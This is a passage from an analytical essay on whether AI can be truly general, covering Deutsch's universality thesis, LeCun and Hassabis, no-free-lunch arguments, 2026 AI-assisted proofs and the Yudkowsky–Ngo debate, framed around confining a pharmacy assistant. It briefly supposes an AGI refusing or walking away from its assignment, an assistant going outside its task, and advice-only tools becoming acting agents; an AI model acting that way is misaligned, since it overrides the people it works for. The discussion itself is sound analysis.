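Rice's theorem does not establish Deutsch's claim. He presents unprovability as a property that an AGI would have and other AI would not, but the theorem applies to web browsers and payroll software as well as to AGI. He also needs to show that no proof exists for one particular program, which the theorem does not show. Taken literally, the claim is also too strong, because an AGI with a fixed amount of memory will never have a thought that needs more memory than it has.

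The dark-matter argument supports the more modest claim that nobody can list an AGI's future discoveries today, since writing the list would mean making the discoveries. But a person who wants to rule out a known idea, such as how to forge a prescription, already has that idea, so they can at least state what they want to prove.

In 2024 Deutsch told Naval that nobody can prove anything about AGI without first having a theory of what it is. By that standard, his own claim about what nobody could prove is a conjecture. He would probably agree, since he thinks such questions call for argument instead of proof. Employers manage without such proofs. A pharmacy can't prove what a new recruit will be thinking in ten years, so it relies on references, supervision and stock checks.

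### The objection from differences between people

If every healthy person is a universal explainer, the large differences in what people can do are puzzling. Patel cited a survey of adult literacy in which 21–24% of Americans scored at the lowest level, unable to do tasks such as totaling a bank deposit slip. He asked whether these people could have created the theory of quantum computing. He also said that the IQ scores of identical twins raised in different adoptive families have a correlation of 0.8, about what one would expect from one person taking the test on two different days.

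Deutsch's answer separates hardware from software. Brain damage limits what some people can learn, but he rules out the idea that a quarter of the population has defective hardware. In his view, the others who fail to learn lack certain knowledge and the desire to go through the process of acquiring it. His example is Brett Hall, who has often said he would like to speak Mandarin. Deutsch argues that nothing about Hall's brain prevents it, but that Hall will never want it enough to do the work. Some of Deutsch's relatives had to migrate a couple of generations ago and quickly learned languages they had never expected to speak.

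Deutsch suggested that adults may respond to some trait the twins share that no researcher has identified, perhaps an aspect of appearance. He told Naval that an inborn difference might even have the opposite of its expected effect. In his example, a baby with better hardware for matching patterns plays with blocks so much that its worried parents send it into the garden, and a child with less of the ability becomes the mathematician.

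Patel thought it simpler to suppose that some people have less cognitive power. On the evidence the two of them discussed, his explanation is the stronger one. Deutsch is right that unrelated things often correlate by chance, but chance does little to explain a correlation as high as 0.8. It is also a lot to assume that some unknown trait affects parents in different families in the same way.

This still doesn't refute universality. Deutsch has always allowed for limits of speed and memory, so he could concede that people differ greatly in both and still claim that all of them could eventually understand quantum computing. That concession would protect the theory from refutation but make it much less informative. If "eventually" might mean three hundred years of study, an employer couldn't use the theory to predict what anyone will manage in a career.

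Deutsch's answer about Mandarin is that Hall could learn the language but will never speak it. An AGI of the same kind would presumably also have some large field that it could master but never does. Deutsch makes a similar point about people when he tells Naval that nobody is proficient at everything society thinks children should master. His theory thus supports the claim that a general system can learn any task, but not the claim that it is, or soon will be, competent at all of them.

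### Three kinds of creativity

Deutsch treats creativity as a single ability. Margaret Boden, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, divided it into three in *The Creative Mind* (1990) and later work:

- **Combinational creativity** puts familiar ideas together in an unfamiliar way, as a poetic image or a political cartoon does.
- **Exploratory creativity** works within an existing style or set of rules and finds possibilities there that nobody had noticed. A new variation in a well-known chess opening is an example.
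- **Transformational creativity** changes the rules themselves, so that people can have ideas that were impossible before. When Arnold Schoenberg gave up the home key, he made possible a kind of music that the old rules excluded.

Deutsch uses "creativity" in a sense closest to transformational creativity. Naval asked him about the popular idea that creativity is just mixing things together, and he objected to the "just". If every idea were a recombination of earlier ones, he said, a skyscraper would contain nothing new since people were banging rocks together. He also guessed that if Mozart had lived longer, an AI could not have synthesised his next great work from the existing works.

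None of Boden's three kinds of creativity depends on who sets the task. Mozart wrote his Requiem because a count ordered it, and Deutsch himself points out that Mozart, who was forced to perform for money as a child, learned music better than anyone else of his time. A creator can therefore produce something new on a subject someone else chose. Whether an AI can do so is now partly an empirical question.

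### Who chose the problems in 2026

In February 2026 the computer scientist Donald Knuth learned that Claude Opus 4.6, an AI model from Anthropic, had solved a problem he had been working on for several weeks. In *Claude's Cycles*, Knuth (2026) welcomed a "dramatic advance in automatic deduction and creative problem solving" and admitted he would have to revise his opinions about generative AI.

The problem, as Engineer's Codex describes it, involves a cube of points, m along each side. Three one-way arrows leave every point, each leading one step along a different dimension, and an arrow that would leave the cube wraps around to the opposite face. The task is to divide all the arrows into three closed routes, each visiting every point exactly once. When m is 3, there are 27 points and 81 arrows, so each route uses 27 arrows. Knuth had solved that case himself, and his friend Filip Stappers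 had found solutions by computer for every m from 4 to 16, but neither had a general method.

The problem arose from a book that Knuth was writing. Stappers gave it to Claude word for word and told Claude to record its progress in a file after every attempt. Claude made 31 explorations, choosing its own approaches to a problem that Knuth and Stappers had selected.

The Riemann hypothesis was a far harder problem. Bernhard Riemann proposed it in 1859, and it sets a tight limit on how far the number of primes up to a given value can differ from a standard estimate. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved it. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and independent groups had confirmed it by the next day. Alpöge had been drawn to the problem since he was a student, according to MoveTheNeedle.news'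 *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). He guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

It isn't yet clear which of Boden's kinds of creativity this was. Williams reports that in March the mathematician Terence Tao said a proof would need either a new type of mathematics, which would be transformational, or a new connection between separate areas, which would be combinational. Alpöge's story of two ideas working together sounds more like a combination, but Williams adds that the proof is too long and rough for anyone to say whether it contains ideas that will be useful elsewhere.

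Deutsch's definition of intelligence also raises doubt about whether the proof explains anything. The proof came to about 17 million lines of code. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version passed 250,000 pages, and that he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". So mathematicians know that the hypothesis is true but don't yet understand why. This is a fair reason for Deutsch to be less impressed than most people, though it may not last. Anthropic researchers have since cut the code to roughly 76,000 lines, and Alpöge expects the argument to become much simpler.

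A defender of Deutsch might also say that people supplied the creative part. Deutsch gave a similar answer when Patel asked about a program that makes a fortune on the stock market. If the program finds obscure trades, he said, the valuable thing was its builder's idea of how to look for them. That may be a reasonable description of the role of Alpöge, an expert who steered the search.

It fits an earlier episode much less well. The Korea Daily's *Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that on 3 August Jarred Sumner, a software developer at Anthropic who had left school at 16 and had no advanced training in mathematics, casually set Claude to work on the hypothesis. Claude went through 650 ideas that failed. Sumner then typed three everyday English words. Claude deployed about 60 subordinate agents and, in a day and a half, produced a proof that raised progress on the problem from 41.6% to 67.2%.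 (The figure is presumably a share of the zeros of Riemann's zeta function, the points where it equals zero: the hypothesis places all the important ones on a single line, and mathematicians had proved this only for some of them.)

Sumner chose the problem and kept the search going, but contributed none of the mathematics. Giving the credit to the mathematicians whose work went into Claude's training data would, by the same reasoning, mean giving a human mathematician's teachers and textbooks the credit for the pupil's theorems.

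These cases suggest that a system can do original work, at least of the combinational and exploratory kinds, on a problem it did not choose. They are weaker evidence about how far that ability extends. Williams raises the possibility that the intelligence needed for the Riemann hypothesis doesn't carry far beyond fields like mathematics and coding, and that a model could prove the hardest theorems but struggle to plan a wedding. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned of the dangers of advanced AI, expects the methods to generalise more widely. In a post that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, he writes that they should extend to "anything you can definitely test", including work on AI itself.

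Even Yudkowsky's range covers only tasks that have a definite test, and Deutsch's AGI belongs outside it. Deutsch's argument is about minds that look for better goals when nobody can say in advance what would count as better. Proving a theorem with a proof-checker is about as different from that as intellectual work can be.

### Choosing what to think about

Deutsch had already given his main reply to this kind of evidence on 24 September 2025, in an exchange with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, at the Berlin headquarters of the publisher Axel Springer. According to Telecomlive's *‘Would that be enough to convince you’*, Altman named Deutsch's *The Beginning of Infinity* as a favourite book, and the host, Mathias Döpfner, surprised him by bringing Deutsch in live from Oxford.

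Altman proposed a test, quoted in Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says GPT-8 will be true AGI*. In it, a future model, GPT-8, works out a theory of quantum gravity, which physicists have sought for decades to reconcile quantum theory with general relativity. The model can also tell the story of how it did so, including "why it decided to work on that". Deutsch agreed that this would convince him.

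Deutsch considers the condition about the story as important as the physics. In The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, he explains that people show they are general intelligences by telling their story. Human thinking, he says, "is primarily about choosing motivations", rather than mechanically turning motivations into actions or prompts into output.

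By this standard Claude's mathematics falls short, however good it is, because Claude worked on the Riemann hypothesis at Sumner's request and later at Alpöge's. But the standard is hard to apply. Supervisors often give doctoral students their topics, and nobody concludes that the students are not thinking. Deutsch could answer that a student decides which parts of the topic matter and could have refused it. But Claude also made many smaller choices, such as which approach to drop and which to pursue. Deutsch does not say how large a choice has to be to count as choosing a motivation.

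Having learned from many scientists' memoirs, a language model could also easily write a moving account of its fascination with gravity, whether or not any such fascination had guided its work. Anyone applying Altman's test would therefore need records of what the model was doing before it chose the problem and what else it could have done.

Windows Central raises the different objection that a model that solved quantum gravity would not necessarily have mastered many other subjects. This is decisive for anyone who measures generality by breadth. Deutsch can reply that generality does not depend on breadth of skill, because a mind able to create one deep explanation for its own reasons could create others and learn whatever it needed to do so.

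That reply limits how far his argument applies to forecasts about ordinary products. A system that brilliantly solves the problems people give it is not an AGI in his sense, so his reasons for expecting an AGI to refuse or walk away do not apply to it. If it goes outside its assignment, the cause will be more mundane, such as a fault in its training or a user asking for something else.

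## LeCun's argument that no mind is general, and Hassabis's reply

Deutsch takes people as proof that a mind without fixed limits can exist. Yann LeCun denies that people have such minds. In December 2025, as he was leaving Meta, he told the podcast *The Information Bottleneck* that "there is no such thing as general intelligence". He said people's view of themselves as general is an illusion. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports the remark along with Demis Hassabis's reply on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect".

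LeCun had already called AGI "kind of a misnomer" in an earlier talk in Paris, quoted in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, because human intelligence is quite specialised. On the podcast his main evidence was chess. Playing well means looking ahead through a branching tree of moves, and people are too slow and remember too little to explore much of it. He also cited Moravec's paradox, the observation that computers could do calculus decades ago while robots still cannot do what any cat can.

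Hassabis replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, which Legg and Hutter's formula measures as the ability to do well across all computable environments. He conceded that any finite system must specialise to some degree around the problems it is learning. By "general" he meant that a system's architecture could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He described human brains and AI foundation models (large general-purpose models) as "approximate Turing Machines". On chess, he found it amazing that people with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering had invented the game at all, along with science and the 747.

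In February 2026 Goldfeder and colleagues, LeCun among them, replied that they were not confusing the two ideas, because people have neither kind of intelligence. They questioned whether even Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever, is good at chess. He is superb compared with other people, they argued, but writing a program that plays far better is not particularly difficult.

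The chess example shows that people reach a low level at one task, not that they can do few tasks. It counts against human generality only if "general" requires close to the best possible performance. Still, LeCun could fairly say that Hassabis's point about inventing chess is weaker than it sounds, because people invented a game that suits people, with six kinds of piece and 64 squares rather than a million.

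### What a universal machine can do

In 1936 Alan Turing described an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, one square at a time, following a fixed table of rules. For example, if the machine reads a 1 while in state 3, a rule might make it write a 0, move right and go to state 5. Each table defines a different machine, and Turing showed that one of them, the universal machine, can do the work of any other. If its tape contains a description of another machine followed by that machine's input, it will produce the same output as that machine. Ordinary computers are universal in this sense, except that their memory is finite.

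A person with a pencil and enough paper is universal too, because people can follow a table of rules. If a beginner worked by hand through the program of a chess engine that examines ten million positions before each move, at one position a minute and without sleep, each move would take 19 years, but the moves would be good enough to beat Carlsen. So people can compute excellent chess in principle, as Hassabis says, and LeCun is still right about games played under a time limit.

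A universal machine can run any program it is given, but it will not necessarily find the program it needs. A home computer from 1985 is as universal as a modern one, but it would learn nothing from a million chess games loaded onto it. Hassabis's claim that brains and foundation models could *learn* anything computable is therefore stronger than the claim that they are approximate Turing machines, and needs separate support. When examples leave several answers possible, what a system learns depends on which answer it favours.

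### The no-free-lunch theorem on three points

The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and others developed in the 1990s, concern exactly this situation. The smallest useful case has three points, and a function that assigns yes or no to each of them. There are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 such functions:

| Function | Point 1 | Point 2 | Point 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| 2 | yes | yes | no |
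| 3 | yes | no | yes |
| 4 | yes | no | no |
| 5 | no | yes | yes |
| 6 | no | yes | no |
| 7 | no | no | yes |
| 8 | no | no | no |

Suppose a learner sees "yes" at point 1 and "no" at point 2. Only functions 3 and 4 fit these answers. Function 3 gives "yes" at point 3 and function 4 gives "no", so either prediction is right for one function and wrong for the other. The same happens with any other pair of answers at the first two points. Every predictor, from a neural network to a tossed coin, is therefore right about point 3 for exactly half of the functions that fit the first two answers.

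Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, prove the general version by the same kind of counting. If there are n points and k possible answers, then after m observations k^(n−m) functions still fit, and at each unseen point they divide equally among the k answers. In one example, the inputs and outputs are the numbers from 0 to 18. A learner sees that a function turns 4 into 4, 8 into 8 and 11 into 11, and has to predict what it does to 0. About 288 quintillion functions fit these observations, and only one nineteenth of them turn 0 into 0, the answer almost anyone would give. For instance, the function that gives the remainder when x + (x−4)(x−8)(x−11) is divided by 19 fits all three observations but turns 0 into 9.

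Ebtekar and colleagues argue that the past success of simple rules does not justify expecting them to succeed again, because the same argument applies one level up. If we treat each past problem as a single observation and the next problem as the unseen point, every possible next problem is equally consistent with the record. A learner that does better than chance must therefore start with an inductive bias, a preference for some hypotheses over others that does not come from data.

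In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a published conversation with Google's James Manyika, LeCun argues from these theorems that any learning system can learn only a small number of tasks efficiently, so "there can never be a completely general intelligence". That is correct if completely general means better than chance across all functions, with each counted equally. But by that standard specialists are no better than generalists, since a dedicated chess program also does no better than chance. A learner does better when its bias matches the problems it will meet, and the theorems do not limit how varied those problems can be.

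### Counting the functions that fit in memory

Goldfeder and colleagues have a second argument, which concerns storage rather than learning. Even if brains are roughly universal computers, they write, with finite memory, time and attention people can handle only a tiny sliver of possible problems. The arithmetic is easy to check:

1. People can fill in a form with n yes-or-no questions in 2^n ways.
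2. A rule that gives a verdict of yes or no on every completed form is one function, and there are 2^(2^n) such rules. With two questions there are 4 completed forms and 16 rules. With three there are 8 forms and 256 rules.
3. A memory of M bits has 2^M possible states, so it can represent at most 2^M different rules.
4. A system that can represent every rule therefore needs at least 2^n bits.

Suppose the pharmacy has a health questionnaire with 50 yes-or-no questions and wants a rule for deciding which customers should see a doctor. There are 2^50 possible sets of answers, or about 1.13 × 10^15, and an arbitrary rule needs one bit for each. A system with 10^15 bits of memory (125 terabytes) therefore cannot represent every possible rule, though it would have enough bits for 49 questions. Each extra question doubles the requirement, so adding memory helps very little. Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick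 point out in *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?* (2016) that with more than 260 questions, a typical rule takes more bits to describe than there are atoms in the universe.

This is a problem for the phrase "given enough time and memory", because for most functions nobody could ever supply enough. But under a typical rule for the 50-question form, admitting to hay fever would change the verdict for one customer and not for the next, with no pattern. The shortest description of the rule would be little shorter than the full list of a million billion verdicts. No pharmacist would want such a rule, and nobody could write it down for a machine to follow. People do have the enormous blind spots that LeCun describes, but these are almost entirely tasks that nobody could ask for.

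### Why one learner can still cover many fields

*General Intelligence Is Not an Illusion*, a blog post from December 2025, argues that LeCun's case succeeds only because he widens the comparison to all possible problems, and proposes that generality means being able to gain competence in new domains. *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, a forum post, similarly dismisses the no-free-lunch theorems on the grounds that an intelligence only has to do well in most environments. Taken literally, that is a mistake, because no learner does well on most functions if every function counts equally. The reply works only if the problems people actually meet are an unusual selection from all possible problems.

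There is good evidence that real-world tasks have structure that a network can exploit. Lin and colleagues consider a program that sorts black-and-white photographs into cats and dogs. With a million pixels and 256 shades of grey, there are 256^1,000,000 possible photographs, far too many to store the answer for each in a table. Yet neural networks with only thousands or millions of adjustable numbers classify such photographs well. Lin and colleagues attribute this to physics: objects mostly interact with what is near them, many laws are the same everywhere, and complicated things consist of simpler parts. A network that exploits these regularities needs exponentially fewer adjustable numbers than one that must be able to represent any function.

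Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, measure the same thing by compression. The chance that some program can shorten a random string by 20 bits is at most about one in 500,000, but real datasets compress easily. They also turned tables about subjects such as airline delays into images, with each pixel standing for one column, and gave them to networks designed for photographs. The networks learned from the tables much better than chance, even though the tables had no spatial structure. Language models also favoured number sequences that short formulas produce, even with random weights and no training. Goldblum and colleagues conclude that a single learner can solve a wide range of problems if it can represent many functions and prefers the simple ones.

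This restores much generality, but not enough to cover "anything computable". One difficulty is that simplicity depends on the language of description. Ebtekar and colleagues accept the experiments and ask, "low complexity relative to what, and why"? Any preference is a preference for simplicity in some language, and past success cannot justify the choice of language because the theorem applies to that justification too.

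Their solution favours short programs that can use all the information a learner already has. Someone who owns a copy of *Hamlet* needs only the title to identify the text, while someone without one would need the whole play. The ideal learner of this kind uses Solomonoff induction, which halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length and predicts with the weighted average of every possible program's predictions. Apart from a fixed constant, a rival can beat it only to the extent that the rival's code already contains information about the data.

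Solomonoff induction is probably the closest thing in mathematics to what Hassabis describes, and Marcus Hutter, who helped develop its theory, works at Hassabis's company. But no computer can carry it out exactly. There is some evidence that modern AI approximates it, which Ebtekar and colleagues call preliminary.

Time is another obstacle, because a problem can be short to describe and still take impossibly long to solve. A modern cipher is a short program, but nobody knows a practical way to work out its key from examples of its output. LeCun makes a related point about the General Problem Solver, a 1950s program by Newell and Simon meant to solve any problem by searching for an answer and checking it. The travelling salesman problem is to find the shortest route that visits every city once and returns home. Twenty cities allow about 60 million billion routes, and a computer checking a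 billion a second would need almost two years. Mathematicians have far better methods, but they rely on the problem's particular structure.

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that "general" has no meaning without a specified family of tasks, how often each occurs, and limits on time, memory and data. By that standard, LeCun's and Hassabis's claims are both incomplete. A brain is very specialised relative to all functions of 50 questions, but very general relative to the jobs listed in a newspaper, given a few years of training for each. Majumdar also proves that even a small change in the mix of tasks can make a system no longer general. For example, the pharmacy's assistant might do well with human patients but fail badly once the chain starts selling medicines for pets.

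### Philosophers on the limits of human thought

Even if the problems worth solving have structure, human minds may be unable to grasp all of it. Several philosophers argued this long before the exchange on X.

In *Reflections on Language* (1975) and other work, Noam Chomsky distinguished problems, which human minds are equipped to solve, from mysteries, which they are not. He observed that a rat can learn many mazes, but not one that requires a particular turn at every prime-numbered junction. People presumably have similar limits, and he argued that these come from the same source as human abilities. The inborn structure that lets children learn a language from scattered examples would also prevent them from learning other possible languages.

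Jerry Fodor used the term "epistemic boundedness" in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983) for the idea that a mind's own organisation restricts which beliefs it can entertain, so that some truths may be unthinkable for it. He thought almost any serious account of the mind would imply that it is bounded in this way. The idea resembles inductive bias but is stronger, because a learner biased against a hypothesis can still reach it with enough data.

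Colin McGinn named a specific case. In *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989) he called a mind "cognitively closed" to a property if its ways of forming concepts can never extend to grasping it. He believed that some natural property of the brain explains consciousness and that people are closed to it:

1. By introspection, people know their own experiences but do not observe the brain.
2. By perception, they observe the brain but never the consciousness in it.
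3. Theories built on perception only introduce concepts that explain what people perceive, so they do not reach the missing property either.

Michael Vlerick and Maarten Boudry replied in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure* (2017) that McGinn confuses two meanings of "understand". People may be able to state the correct theory without grasping it intuitively. In quantum mechanics, for example, physicists use equations that nobody can really picture. Another example may be the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough for any flat map if neighbouring regions must differ. Its proof depends on a computer checking hundreds of cases, and mathematicians still lack an illuminating explanation of why it is true.

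That seems right, and it weakens McGinn's third step, but it does not show that people can state every true theory, as Deutsch's claim that people are universal explainers requires. Nobody can settle the question by producing a truth that people cannot think of. Closure of this kind would matter very little to an employer, though, because a pharmacist who could never understand the solution to the mind–body problem could still learn law, accounting and Portuguese.

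### Limited resources and the case for specialists

Goldfeder and colleagues also have practical reasons for rejecting generality as a goal. They point out that energy is finite, so if a system spread a fixed amount over infinitely many tasks, each task's share would approach zero. This is a good objection to a machine that prepares for everything in advance, but a much weaker one to a machine that learns tasks as they arise, roughly as people do. Preparing for one task also often helps with another, as arithmetic helps with both bookkeeping and calculating doses.

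Training one model on several tasks sometimes makes it worse at some of them, a problem called "negative transfer". The tasks compete for the same internal capacity, or their examples push the weights in opposite directions. Many large models reduce the problem by sending each piece of input to a specialised part of the network. Goldfeder and colleagues treat this as an admission that specialisation works better. In a sense it is, but users still get a single system that can do everything its parts can do between them.

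Their favourite example of a specialist is AlphaFold, which made dramatic gains by concentrating on protein structure. They argue that a system that also had to fold laundry would be unlikely to match it. They accept that developers will need less and less knowledge of biology to build such systems as computing power replaces hand-made design, but they still expect a system to benefit from working only on proteins. Experiments are needed to establish how well specialists perform against broad models, and a later section compares the two.

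In place of AGI, Goldfeder and colleagues propose "superhuman adaptable intelligence", a system that could adapt to exceed people at any task they can do, and to perform useful tasks they cannot. They would measure it by how quickly it learns new skills, but leave open how to decide which tasks are useful. LeCun has since made a similar point about intelligence in general. In The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"*, he borrows a line based on the psychologist Jean Piaget, that intelligence is "what you do when you don't know".

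Goldfeder and colleagues doubt that language models will reach that goal, partly because errors accumulate. A model with a 0.1% chance of a fatal error at each step has less than a one in 20,000 chance of completing 10,000 steps. This calculation assumes that the model never notices and repairs a mistake. Astra's hours of independent work and Claude's enormous proof suggest that current models often repair their mistakes, so this part of the argument now looks weak.

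### What each view implies for confinement

If LeCun is right that no system can learn every possible task, the first step of the argument against confinement is false as literally stated. But this barely helps a company that wants to confine an assistant to pharmacy work, because the tasks beyond the system's reach are mostly patternless functions that no customer would request. The forum discussion *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety* quotes him as expecting machines to "eventually surpass human intelligence in all domains where humans are intelligent", and one reader there remarks that such machines would meet most people's definition of AGI. They would be specialised in LeCun's sense, but they could still do algebra homework, write cover letters and forge prescriptions.

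"Specialised" can also mean competent in one field, as AlphaFold is. That kind of specialisation would narrow what a product can do, and companies will have a commercial reason to choose it if negative transfer is severe enough. But neither the no-free-lunch theorem nor the counting argument makes this choice necessary, because both are compatible with a single system that covers every human occupation.

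Hassabis's thesis is about what a system could learn, and implies nothing about what it can do now, how it will behave, or what people may use it for. A railway ticket machine contains an ordinary computer, which is universal apart from its finite memory, but it does nothing but sell tickets, because the operator installs one program and gives passengers no way to load another. A foundation model is harder to restrict in this way because it already has thousands of abilities when it is installed, and any user can ask for one in plain English.

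LeCun said on the podcast that being intelligent does not make something want to dominate, and he told Manyika that people will remain the boss of AI research assistants cleverer than they are. He may be right, but neither claim follows from human intelligence being specialised, because a narrow system could pursue its one goal ruthlessly and a very broad one could follow orders.

Superhuman adaptable intelligence would make confinement harder in one respect. Goldfeder and colleagues want specialists that learn new skills as fast as possible, but the faster a specialist can learn, the less its present narrowness helps us predict what it will be able to do next month. A pharmacy that bought one would need to know who controls its further training and whether it can learn new skills from customers while it works.

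## The argument that hard tasks require general ability

One argument for broad scope is that any system able to do a hard enough job will also be able to do much else, whether or not its developer wanted that. Eliezer Yudkowsky defended this view in 2021 in a series of long written conversations with Richard Ngo, an AI researcher then at OpenAI. Nate Soares, who moderated the conversations, later wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) with Yudkowsky, and the book's website discusses much of the same material for a general audience.

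Neither of them thinks that a general mind can do everything. The website's page *Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?* concedes that people can't learn to do everything that is physically possible, and treats generality as a matter of degree. So LeCun's mathematics barely weakens their argument, which depends on how much useful tasks have in common.

### From a hard job to a broad skill

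Pieced together from the conversations and the website, the argument has four steps:

1. A hard goal in the real world breaks into many subproblems from different fields, and nobody can list them all in advance.
2. The easiest way to solve so many is a reusable skill of modelling the world, planning and learning, so training tends to find that skill before it finds a separate trick for each subproblem.
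3. The skill isn't tied to the field in which the system acquired it.
4. A system that does the hard job well can therefore do, or quickly learn, many other things.

Suppose the pharmacy chain next asks for a system that will halve medicine shortages in all its shops within a year. That system would have to forecast winter illness, read supply contracts, work out why one depot always delivers late, and notice that several managers are hoarding stock. It would discover some of these problems only after an earlier fix had failed. Yudkowsky doubts that a rule book could replace judgement in such work, because the right action depends on so many details that a book covering every case would be impossibly large. A mind that can model the situation and search for a good action would not need such a book.

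To illustrate the second step, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine two people who have just moved to a new town. Alice memorises the routes to the hardware store, the grocery and her office. Beth studies a map. Alice may well be quicker on her own routes, but Beth can drive anywhere, avoid rush-hour traffic, and perhaps even help design the streets of another town. On this view, a developer who trained a system on enough errands would end up with one that can find its way anywhere, as Beth can.

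Yudkowsky illustrated the third step with cars. A system trained only on red cars that learns to drive them very well will also be able to drive blue ones, because the two tasks have nearly everything in common. He allowed that one might try to build a system that can drive a blue car but refuses to.

He also kept correcting summaries that made him sound more certain than he was. He thinks people with enough understanding could build almost any combination of abilities, and that breadth comes "by default" from the methods developers are likely to discover first. The argument is therefore a forecast about engineering. It is hard to apply because, as Yudkowsky and Soares admit, there is no mature formal theory of generality, and without one nobody can calculate how hard a task must be before breadth appears.

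The history of AI gives this argument some support. Deep Blue, the program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, could play only chess. But a variant of the algorithm behind AlphaGo, which mastered the board game Go, broke records in chess and did very well at Atari video games. This is good evidence that the method is general, but weaker evidence that any one trained system is, because the developers trained a new network for each game and the Go player couldn't play chess. Language models are a better example. In a 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, the economist Robin Hanson expected AI to need separate training in many fields. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, generalised more widely, and from a simpler design, than even Yudkowsky had argued AI would.

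### What human evolution shows

Humans can solve engineering problems, such as rocketry, that evolution never selected them to solve. The hardest one most of our ancestors faced was something like making a spear, but their descendants have built machines that fly faster than a falcon and dive deeper than a whale. According to *General intelligence*, an article on the LessWrong forum, a bee is born able to build hives and a beaver has an instinct for building dams, while a person can look at both and imagine a huge dam with a honeycomb structure inside.

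Yudkowsky argues that natural selection favoured genes that made people better at chipping flint handaxes and outwitting other people, and that the same genes also enabled people to build nuclear power stations. If selection for such narrow tasks could produce broad abilities, training an AI on mathematics or engineering might do so too.

Ngo disputed the comparison on several grounds, including what he called the genomic bottleneck. Genes can't carry what parents have learned, so every child has to start again, which puts heavy pressure on a species to become good at learning in general. A neural network keeps what it learns in its weights and faces no such pressure. Yudkowsky agreed that this was an important difference.

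Human brains are about three times the size of chimpanzee brains and have much the same structure, and the two lineages separated fairly recently. Ngo thought it unlikely that a new kind of thinking had appeared in so short a time. He attributed most of the difference in ability to larger brains, some small adaptations for imitating others and learning language, and a rich culture to learn from. On this account, chimpanzees already have reasonably general intelligence, but it has never been directed at science.

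Human evolution is good evidence that narrow selection can create a very wide *learnable* scope, but it took thousands of generations of accumulated knowledge to turn that scope into present competence. A person from 50,000 years ago had much the same brain as people today but could not have made even a metal pot. The American moon programme depended on engineers who had built rockets for Germany during the Second World War, and those engineers depended on centuries of chemistry and metalworking. A language model can skip this slow accumulation because it learns from the written record of that knowledge during pretraining.

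The evolutionary record also contains far more specialists than generalists. Yudkowsky draws a lesson from this too. He points out that iron claws would be useful to many animals, but none has evolved an instinct for smelting, so perhaps specialised instincts can't solve problems of that kind. Ngo answered that engineers can easily make some things that are nearly impossible for evolution to produce, such as wheels, and that people can step in wherever a specialised AI gets stuck. Ngo's argument seems stronger to me for the near future, when there will still be plenty of people to help.

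### Ngo's case for capable specialists

Ngo noted that people once expected chess, Go, the video game StarCraft and the prediction of protein structure to each need something close to general intelligence, but systems with very little generality solved them all. He expected this pattern to continue until AI was superhuman at proving theorems, programming and many kinds of science. Such systems could lack abilities that their training had never rewarded. For example, an AI trained on experiments lasting a few hours might reason superbly about the data but forget what it was doing if left running for a month.

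Yudkowsky allowed a possible exception for mathematics. He thought that a shallow system with a very wide memory and a deep search might prove a theorem only mildly beyond human reach, such as the ABC conjecture in number theory, though he wasn't sure. He also said he was "pretty fine" with the idea that something might prove the Riemann hypothesis before advanced AI ends the world, as he expects it to. The proof that Claude and Alpöge found in November 2026 therefore doesn't contradict his view. It doesn't support his view either, because Claude already had broad abilities from pretraining when it started on the problem, and its success doesn't show that the mathematics required them.

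Yudkowsky argued that narrow ability isn't enough for work that involves the physical world. A scientist has to form hypotheses about hidden causes and then plan experiments to tell them apart, and he thought this planning carries over to everything else. His example was designing molecular machines. He said that if the kind of thinking used to predict how proteins fold were enough for this task, a successor to AlphaFold could do it as safely as AlphaFold does its present job, but he didn't believe it was enough.

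Ngo also proposed separating the planner from the agent, so that an AI could write excellent plans for people to read without trying to bring anything about. Yudkowsky replied that a single line of code could connect such a planner to the controls, and that a plan strong enough to overcome all obstacles is dangerous whoever carries it out. The reply is a fair warning about what a careless owner might do, but since the owner has to add the line, it concerns how people may use the planner more than what the planner itself does.

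Events since 2021 have complicated both Ngo's and Yudkowsky's positions. Astra's 12-hour tasks make Ngo's forgetful scientist look less typical. Yudkowsky suspected that adding more layers to GPT-3's design would not lead to a GPT-6 that was a true AGI. A GPT-6 now exists, but developers have added so much reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) that his guess is hard to judge. Some of that training seems to fit Ngo's view better. Mechanize, a company that builds practice environments for AI, says each one takes one engineer about a week and is meant to repair one observed failure. If models succeeded mainly through a deep, reusable skill, developers should need fewer such repairs as models improve.

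### Gwern's argument that tools become agents

The pharmacy could try to avoid the problem by buying a system that only gives advice. Holden Karnofsky, then head of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested in 2011 and 2012 that advanced AI might work like Google Maps, which scores the possible routes and displays the best one, leaving the driver to decide. Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that advice-only systems will lose out to ones that act.

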